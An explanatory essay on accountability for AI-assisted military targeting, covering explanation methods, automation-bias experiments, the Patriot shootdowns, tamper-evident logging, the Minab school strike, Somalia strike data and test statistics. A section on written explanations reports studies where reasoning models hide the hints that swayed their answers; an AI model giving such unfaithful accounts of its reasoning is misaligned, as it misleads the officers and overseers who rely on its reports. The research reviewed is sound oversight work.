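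Object detectors are closer to the military case. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports insertion scores on ordinary photographs of 0.08 for Grad-CAM, 0.15 for a method that covers random parts of the image, and 0.22 for its own search. On rare kinds of object, the scores fell to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09. The search needed roughly 2,000 runs of the detector for each explanation, which is fine for a developer but awkward for an operator with a queue of detections to check.

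Explanation methods also often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They trace much of the disagreement to hidden choices such as the comparison image. Lindelauf and Meerveld write that explanations of object detectors often degrade when the data change, which is when an operator would need them most.

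### Explanations in words

A language model can generate explanations of its answers in sentences, which are easier to read than heat maps. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether that text is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that somebody thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

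In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 percent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of judging the same texts gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. An earlier test that Young cites found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

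When the hint was another person's opinion, almost half of the explanations did not mention it. An officer in a command post might remark that a convoy looks hostile, then receive an assessment that agrees and cites the spacing of the vehicles but not the remark. The officer would take this as independent confirmation.

Which text the officer sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, searched 10,506 influenced cases for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. These words show that the text refers to the hint, but not that it acknowledges the hint's influence. Still, a system that displays only the final answer would hide much of the evidence the officer could use.

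Other research is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. Following a hint needs hardly any reasoning, so hint tests may underestimate faithfulness on hard problems. But the same summary cites work showing that models often continue to "reason" long after they have settled on an answer. The text is good enough to be worth searching for signs of trouble, and not good enough to accept as a record of why a model recommended a strike. (Supervising agents over many steps raises further problems.)

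### What user studies found

Even a faithful explanation helps only if it changes what people do. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid research teams to develop explanation methods and test them on users. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

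A targeting cell would hope for that last finding, but these are general lessons from separate teams with different tasks, many of which had little to do with war. A preference for explanations also isn't evidence that they prevent errors.

Some later experiments found the opposite effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make the person and AI together more accurate.

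That can do harm, as the invented launcher detector with 80 correct flags and 198 false ones shows. Suppose analysts accept 70 percent of the correct flags and 30 percent of the false ones, and a persuasive explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. They would then accept 8 more correct flags and about 20 more false ones.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led participants to follow wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. The researchers suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that they skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer when reading the explanation is as much work as solving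 the problem.

This fits a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The review found that the most effective designs prompted users to verify the output independently. Simplistic explanations and very demanding ones could both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For the tanker, an arrow to the supposed launch tube with a sharper picture of that spot would probably help more than a heat map, because the analyst could see in a few seconds that there is no tube.

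### How far people follow advice without reasons

Experiments on automation bias use an adviser that gives no reasons. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

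In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often if the adviser was well tested, and less often if they had done well in practice. With an AI adviser, the predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent at its peak for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

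The curve measures reliance rather than bias, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so it was sensible for many of them to follow an adviser described as well tested. Background in AI predicted little of the variation in who switched.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors in a follow-up study. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

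The cadets were better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly during practice against the public's 52 percent, but the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for this. They think military training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public sample dated from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets had chosen to take part. No cadet faced an enemy or a queue of real targets, or used the adviser long enough to become complacent.

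Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected right advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials. If half the advice was right, people rejected nine in ten pieces of right advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often future officers ignore good advice, though it is decent evidence that some of them resist wrong advice better than civilians do.

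### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the crews of two American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down friendly aircraft after accepting wrong classifications from their systems. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

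Friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by answering a coded radio signal, and this identification failed too. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid, and note that established practice favoured the automated settings. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

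Patriot classified tracks using rules that engineers had written and could read, not a neural network. The system was opaque only in practice, to a crew who saw a symbol on a screen and had a minute to act. An explanation might have accurately listed the track's speed, its path and the missing reply from the identification equipment, but this might well have made the crew more certain of the classification. They needed a reason to doubt it, such as a warning that the rules were broad enough to fit a descending jet, or a quick way to ask headquarters whether friendly aircraft were nearby.

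Disregarding a system when it is right can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. An explanation that only made operators more suspicious would not have prevented this.

### May an army use a system that nobody understands?

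One view is that lawful judgement requires an explanation. Humanitarian law obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a score is the only evidence, a commander who can't examine the basis for it hasn't verified the target. Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that defence organisations need a clear understanding of what happens inside these systems, and suggest contracts that give trusted government partners access to suppliers' proprietary software.

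The usual argument against requiring explanations is that the law requires verification of the target, not the software. An analyst who can see the launcher in a second image has verified it, even if nobody can explain why the software marked it. An explanation that misrepresents how the software reached its result could make matters worse by raising the analyst's confidence without adding evidence. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) also observes that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. But a commander can question a human analyst, ask for the file and hold the analyst responsible for a careless answer. The argument is also much weaker when there is no second image to check, as when software rates how likely a person is to be a militant.

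Others consider demonstrated reliability enough. Wood argues that an opaque system would deserve trust, in several senses of the word, if it had worked as intended in a wide variety of tests and held back when a target was unclear. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can in principle check the identification and retrain the model if it was wrong.

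But a test record covers only the conditions in the tests, and for plans and predictions there may be no record to collect. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. He also cites an argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. An operator who reviews 50 boxes a day from a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time will see about one wrong box every 20 working days, and would have to stay equally careful the whole time to catch it.

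When a system draws a box around a visible vehicle, a good record in similar conditions and a careful look at the image are probably enough for the user to judge the result. The user needs to see the underlying evidence when the system rates a person or predicts what an enemy will do, because there is nothing else to check.

Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque systems as handlers treat trained animals. Armies have long used dogs, although nobody fully understands them and they sometimes disobey. A handler learns from long experience when a dog is reliable and senses when something is wrong, often without being able to say how. The analogy also rightly places responsibility on the handler, who decides when to let the dog off the leash.

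Wood and Rebera add that good judgement can't be reduced to rules. In their example, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard who reviews the video sees that he has no weapon. The guard can prevent the harm without an explanation of the system's mistake. They also treat judgement as a limited resource, which is an argument against using it on thousands of routine boxes.

Learning when to trust a detector is harder than learning when to trust a dog, though. A dog shows how sure it is by hesitating or straining at the leash, whereas the experimental Air Force program showed 90 percent confidence while it was mostly wrong. A handler also sees at once whether the dog has found the explosive, but an analyst may never learn what a strike hit. Wood accepts that being familiar with a system doesn't directly enable operators to predict its behavior, and that they also need some technical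 knowledge.

Software also changes in a way that animals don't, because developers may retrain a model within weeks, as they did for Ukraine. The new version can have different weaknesses even though its yellow boxes look the same, so the instincts an operator formed on the old version may be wrong. A force that took the analogy seriously would have operators practise with every new version, on examples that include its known mistakes, before using it on real targets.

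## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

When a strike goes wrong, an investigator has to find out which version of the software was running, what data it received and what its users saw. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that this information was recorded. The launcher model that adds up points for length, axles and a launch tube is very easy to interpret, but if it runs on a laptop that keeps no log, nobody can tell a month later what data it received about a particular vehicle. A neural network's scores, on the other hand, can remain unexplained even when everything is logged.

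Engineers can often investigate afterwards why a detector gave a particular score. If the log includes the image and the exact weights, they can hide the track or the dust, rerun the detector and see how the score changes. They can't do this if nobody saved the input, so the log usually matters more to an investigation than the heat map.

### From the source data to the click

A usable record starts long before the model runs, with data provenance: who or what produced each piece of data, when, and who has changed it since. A database may mark an entry "updated 2025" because somebody corrected the spelling of a town, while the photograph behind the entry is from 2013. Each fact therefore needs at least two dates, when somebody observed it and when somebody last checked that it was still true. If 1 percent of military sites change their use every year, then among 100 entries that nobody has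 checked for ten years, about $100 \times (1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 10$ are wrong.

The labelling history records the instructions annotators followed, how often they disagreed and who settled the disagreements. For Lavender, it would show whether the definition of "Hamas operative" included rescue workers when the training data were made.

Two different model files can carry the same version number, such as 4.2, so the number alone does not identify a model. The training record links the weights to the data, code and settings that produced them. The configuration covers whatever users or administrators can change without retraining, most importantly the threshold.

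For each use, the software should save the input and the full output, including the scores of the runner-up classes. It should separately record what the operator saw, since a screen may show only the top label or hide a warning behind a menu. Finally, it should record what the operator did, including how long it took and which other sources the operator opened.

Here is a record for the invented milk tanker:

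| Layer | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Drone frame, 14 March, 09:42; map of the area last checked in June 2019 | How old was the information? |
| Labelling history | Training set 17; 2,100 launchers, 900 trucks, no milk tankers | Could the model have learned the difference? |
| Model | Detector 4.2, training run 88, fingerprint of the weights file | Was this the model that passed the tests? |
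| Configuration | Threshold 0.7, lowered from 0.8 on 12 March by Major K. | Who decided how much error to accept? |
| Output | Launcher 0.84, truck 0.11, bus 0.04 | What did the model compute? |
| Display | Box with "launcher, 0.84"; warning about the old map in a closed side panel | What could the analyst have known? |
| Analyst's action | Accepted after 9 seconds; no second image opened | What checking took place? |
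| Approval | Colonel R., 09:58; legal review of the written summary only | Who authorised the strike, and on what evidence? |
| Outcome | Strike at 10:05; complaint from a dairy on 16 March | Was the label right? |

With this record, an investigator would know whom to question and what to ask. The developers would have to explain why the training set had no tankers, and Major K. why the threshold went down two days before the strike. The analyst's nine seconds would look worse without the display entry, which shows that the software had placed the warning out of view. The record should also include the outcome, so that the developers can relabel the frame for the next training set.

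### Logs that nobody can quietly change

People who fear blame have a motive to alter a log. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this but makes it detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function it is practically impossible to find a second file with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also includes the previous one:

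$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the values on either side are joined together. If somebody edits record 500 in a log of 13,000, $h_{500}$ and every fingerprint after it change.

A person who controls the whole log could simply recalculate the chain. The defence is to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with somebody else, such as an inspector general. That office learns nothing about the contents, so the method also works for secret records. An army could publish a fingerprint today and show a court with security clearance in ten years that the file hasn't changed since. (If a record has only a few possible contents, an outsider could guess them and compare fingerprints, so the software adds a long random number first.)

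The chain protects an entry whether it is true or false. The battalion in Rafah that reportedly recorded around 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists could have done so in a tamper-evident log. The chain also doesn't show that an event went unlogged, unless the software numbers events automatically as they happen.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. For a machine-learning system, it should also list the datasets, the public pretrained model the developers started from and the companies that supplied the labels. If somebody discovers poisoned images in an open collection such as xView, a force with these lists can search them to find every affected system. Without them, it has to ask each contractor, who may not remember. But a supplier can only list what it knows, and for a large foundation model the entry for training data may be little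 more than "web pages". The lists also need protection, because an enemy could use them to learn which public model to practise its attacks on.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a small partisan outlet's summary of the main reporting on the case. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157. In March, Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's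 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, gave 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. The prosecutor works for a party to the war, but his count is probably the best figure because it came later than the American ones and breaks the dead down by category. Many reports describe a girls' school, but the count lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils.

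The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But a database kept by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as part of the compound. Within two weeks of the strike, the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had fired on coordinates from that database.

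People missed several chances to correct the old classification. According to press accounts, an analyst made a note about the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the target database, so people using the database wouldn't have seen it. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. The school was also easy to find in public sources. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

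Maven's contribution is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing in war. Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor a week later, also blamed people. The compound was probably on a target list the United States had built over decades, and AI was mostly meant for finding unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have rechecked the list in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources thought such software might well have caught the mistake.

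However, much of Albergotti's account describes how targeting normally works, and the military experts in it didn't know whether anyone had requested the comparison. In September and October 2026, Bloomberg published reports based on the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the review blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not part of the investigation, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

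These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. A stale entry could have gone into Maven, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and a reviewer could have treated the recommendation as fresh confirmation. The original error would then be human, and the software would have made one old source look like two. That is a guess, though. "Over-reliance on AI" could equally mean that planners expected the software to catch outdated entries, or that it produced targets faster than anyone could review them. Records could settle most of this:

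| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven propose the site, or did a planner take it from an existing list? | Origin of the nomination, with time and user |
| Did the recommendation rest on the old database entry? | Inputs to that recommendation |
| Did the person who approved the target see a warning? | Contents of that person's screen |
| Who dismissed the warning, and for what reason? | User actions in the target-development platform |
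| Did anyone compare old and new images? | Requests for image analysis |
| Did anyone on the targeting staff read the 2019 note? | Access log of the analyst's tool |

The investigation has been slow and contested. Lawmakers say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that the command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official as saying that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Another official told CNN that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers, KEYT reports. In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been all but complete for months and would be withheld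 until after the 3 November elections. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the military site next door had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This is consistent with the outdated-database account, in which the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, but the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

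Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The value of this change depends on whether each check draws on a separate source. Software that compares new images with old ones could catch a case like Minab, but checking a target against the same database would confirm the mistake.

### Somalia before and after Maven

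Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tried to study Maven's effects without access to official records. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used the group's database of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived at an airbase in December 2017, and compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike are calculated from them:

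| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence, because it is based on roughly 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would still appear perhaps one time in four.

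Maven might explain part of the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the number had more than doubled before Maven could have had much effect. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. A change in the rules is a more likely cause. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi also cites this change, along with approval of strikes at lower ranks and wider use of private contractors. The "before" period therefore includes nine months of looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

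The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars works from local reports, which it grades for quality, and much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, gives between 91 and 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or that had fairly good reporting. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone, so it must include weaker reports, or incidents that Airwars added or upgraded later.

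None of this shows that Maven was harmless. These figures also don't support a Palantir spokesperson's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

The number of strikes in which Maven played a part is secret, and that limits the study more than any other problem. If Maven assisted a fifth of the 153 strikes and doubled the risk to civilians in those, from 15 to 30 percent, the share of all strikes that harmed civilians would rise only from 15 to 18 percent. If Maven halved the risk instead, the share would fall to 13.5 percent. Both changes are too small to detect in a sample this size. Recording whether Maven assisted each strike, in a single yes-or-no field, would let researchers compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same year under the same rules. Even then, 31 assisted strikes would be a small sample, and the comparison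 could be skewed if commanders used Maven for harder targets.

One case from Syria shows how long such information can stay hidden. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The detection was correct and would have counted as a success in an accuracy test. To judge the decision, an investigator would need to know what else the commander saw and why the commander believed the people inside were enemies.

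### Records and responsibility

The law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a court needs to know what was on the commander's screen when they approved the strike. If the commander saw a warning that the intelligence was old and dismissed it in two seconds, they may have been reckless. If the software generated the warning but never displayed it, the court would instead have questions for whoever designed and accepted the interface. The strike's outcome is the same in both cases, so the court can establish only from a log whether the warning appeared and how the commander responded.

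A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument doesn't depend on knowing what each individual did. But the records would show whether the failure was isolated or routine, and a routine failure could have affected any of the more than 1,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck in the first 24 hours.

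Detailed logs of operators' actions can also make it too easy to blame the last person in the chain. If an analyst has 20 seconds per target, the log shows only "approved", and the decision to allow only 20 seconds may have been made in a meeting that nobody minuted. A fair record therefore has to cover the people who set thresholds, staffing and pace, as the entry for Major K. does in the invented example.

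An armed force also learns from its records, but they are of little use if nobody is required to review them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Hudson (2026) objects in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

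### What gets in the way

Classification is often legitimate, since footage can reveal what a sensor can see. But it also covers facts that would help an enemy very little, such as the number of strikes that involved AI. When Amnesty challenged US Africa Command over civilian deaths in Somalia, the command replied that the findings were unlikely given intelligence it could not disclose, an answer outsiders can't test. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. As a result, nobody could repeat Shabibi's comparison with official figures for the current campaign.

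If a company runs a proprietary model on its own servers, the armed force may know only the model's product name, and the company can update the model without changing that name. Investigators who want to rerun a query from February need the company to have kept February's weights, but it has little reason to keep them once the Pentagon has switched to another supplier. A contract can require the company to give each version a fixed identifier and to store old versions for a set number of years. Even with the same weights, many language models choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the second time. The log therefore has to include the answer itself and, for agents whose memory changes as they work, the state of that memory.

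Devices without a connection may leave no record. An attack drone that has lost its link and steers itself to a target destroys its log on impact. It could send a short summary while the link still works, with the model version, the last confirmed target and a small image, but this would not cover the final seconds, when nobody could intervene. Devices that come back can upload their logs later if they are designed to. Records can still be lost when a device returns. The Navy's patrol aircraft came back from every mission, but crews erased the hard drives.

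The volume of video also makes it hard to keep everything. One stream at 5 megabits per second fills 54 gigabytes a day, and 50 drones filming around the clock would fill almost a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, in a year. Keeping only the frames in which the software drew a box would reduce storage and preserve nearly everything needed to study false alarms, but it would discard every launcher or civilian the software missed, so nobody could calculate recall from the archive. Also keeping a small random sample of the other frames, say one in a thousand, would take little extra storage and preserve some evidence of what the software missed.

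## What can testing establish, and how much is enough?

An army can use a random sample of archived frames to estimate afterwards how many launchers its detector missed, but it would rather know before anyone relies on the detector. Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that evidence against stated criteria. Both steps are hard for machine learning, because the tests cover far fewer conditions than the system will meet, and somebody has to decide how many errors are too many.

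US practice separates developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical specifications and the contract while they are still building it. Operational testing examines tactics and ways of using the system, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). The Department of Defense now has AI guidance for both. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on developmental testing. The department's AI office, CDAO, has also published four frameworks covering models, integrated systems, human users and operations, according to its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024).

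### One detector, five stages

Suppose a company has built a new launcher detector for a drone. The table gives invented results for its tests, from the laboratory to the field.

| Stage | Result | What the result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Finds 90% of launchers in images the company has never seen | The trained model, on images like these |
| Integration | Finds 86% on the drone's own computer | The model as installed, with this camera and data link |
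| Human-system testing | Analysts confirm 80% of launchers, and wrongly confirm one false box in eight | The model together with its users |
| Operational testing | A unit locates 65% of launchers before they move, against 50% without the detector | The whole unit, on a realistic mission |
| Monitoring | Finds 70% in the first month of snow | The installed model, in current conditions |

The company could honestly advertise 90 percent, even though the unit finds only 65 percent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a component may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

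Testing a model starts with checking whether the image data are correct and correctly labelled and, separately, whether they suit the mission. Correctly labelled desert images, for example, would not suit a force going to the jungle. The Department of Defense's manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to tune the settings, and they share an ordinary test set with the testers. The fourth set, the independent test data, has no items in common with the others and must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example. Developers never see this set, because they could otherwise keep adjusting the model until it did well on the test.

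Testers also need to know what the developers tried to maximise. The Department of Defense's guidebook has the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose supplier earns more for catching every attack. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the alarm may go off too often for anyone to use it. Standard compromise scores don't solve this. The popular F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

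$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does one with 60 percent precision and 90 percent recall. A commander would usually prefer one to the other, because the first misses four in ten launchers and four in ten of the second's detections are wrong.

During integration, engineers may compress the model to fit the drone's computer, and the drone's video may be grainier than the laboratory images. CDAO advises adding components one at a time and testing after each, because if the camera, the software and the model all change together, nobody can tell which caused the four-point drop.

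In human-system testing, ordinary analysts, rather than engineers or what CDAO calls "golden" crews, should use the detector. Testers measure whether the analysts' reliance on it matches its performance, and whether they still understand its output when the workload suddenly rises. CDAO concedes that there is no off-the-shelf measure of whether the software's explanations help.

Operational testing adds a realistic mission and an enemy. Related "live fire" tests, which examine how well a system survives attack, must include data poisoning and attempts to evade the model. The comparison with a unit that lacks the detector is the most useful result in the table because it shows what the detector adds to soldiers' existing abilities.

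After fielding, testers watch for changes in performance. The manual calls for a plan that identifies which changes require new tests, and for ways to return to an earlier version of the software. Software can detect that the new images look different, even if nobody has labelled them. The 70 percent in the last row is much harder to measure, because somebody has to go through the video and find the launchers the detector missed.

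### How many clean trials are enough?

Some errors are serious enough that testers want to see none at all. Suppose each trial shows the software one school, clinic or similar building, and a trial fails if the software marks the building as a military site. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers find the value of $p$ for which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

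$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This $p$ is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because software with a higher rate would get through the same testing without a failure less than one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
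| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A run of 299 trials without a failure supports a claim of 99 percent reliability. Whether 99 percent is enough depends on how often the force will use the software and what happens when it fails. Across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 130 failures. To show that the expected number of failures across that many targets is no more than one, testers would need roughly 39,000 trials without a failure.

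A strict test also rejects good systems. Software with a failure rate of half a percent, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 trials, which gives the same confidence and raises the good system's chance of passing to 32 percent. Running more trials can reduce both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one, but it costs more.

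The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 299 clean trials are spread evenly over ten conditions, such as snow, fog and dusk, each condition gets about 30, and the failure rate in snow could still be nearly 10 percent. Showing 99 percent reliability in each condition takes 2,990 clean trials in total. Even then, each of the ten claims has a 5 percent risk of error. To be 95 percent confident in all ten at once, testers would need 528 clean trials per condition, or 5,280 in total.

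### When a thousand frames are only a few trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and video frames aren't. If a drone circles one truck for ten minutes, every frame has the same truck, light and camera. A detector that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right too, so the second frame adds little evidence. Survey statisticians use a correction that also works as a rough guide here:

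$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number per flight, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one flight are. It is 0 if frames from the same flight are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. If $\rho = 0.5$, 3,000 frames from ten flights, with 300 from each, are worth about 20 independent trials. A tester who counted all 3,000 as independent would report a failure rate below 0.1 percent, but the evidence supports only "below 14 percent". Ten more such flights would double the equivalent number of independent trials, while collecting ten times as many frames from the same flights would barely increase it.

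Neighbouring frames can also undermine the withheld test set. The manual forbids that set from sharing any item with the training data, but two frames a second apart count as different items. If one goes into each set, the model is tested on a picture nearly identical to one it was trained on. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the frames from a flight, or better, from a place, in the same set.

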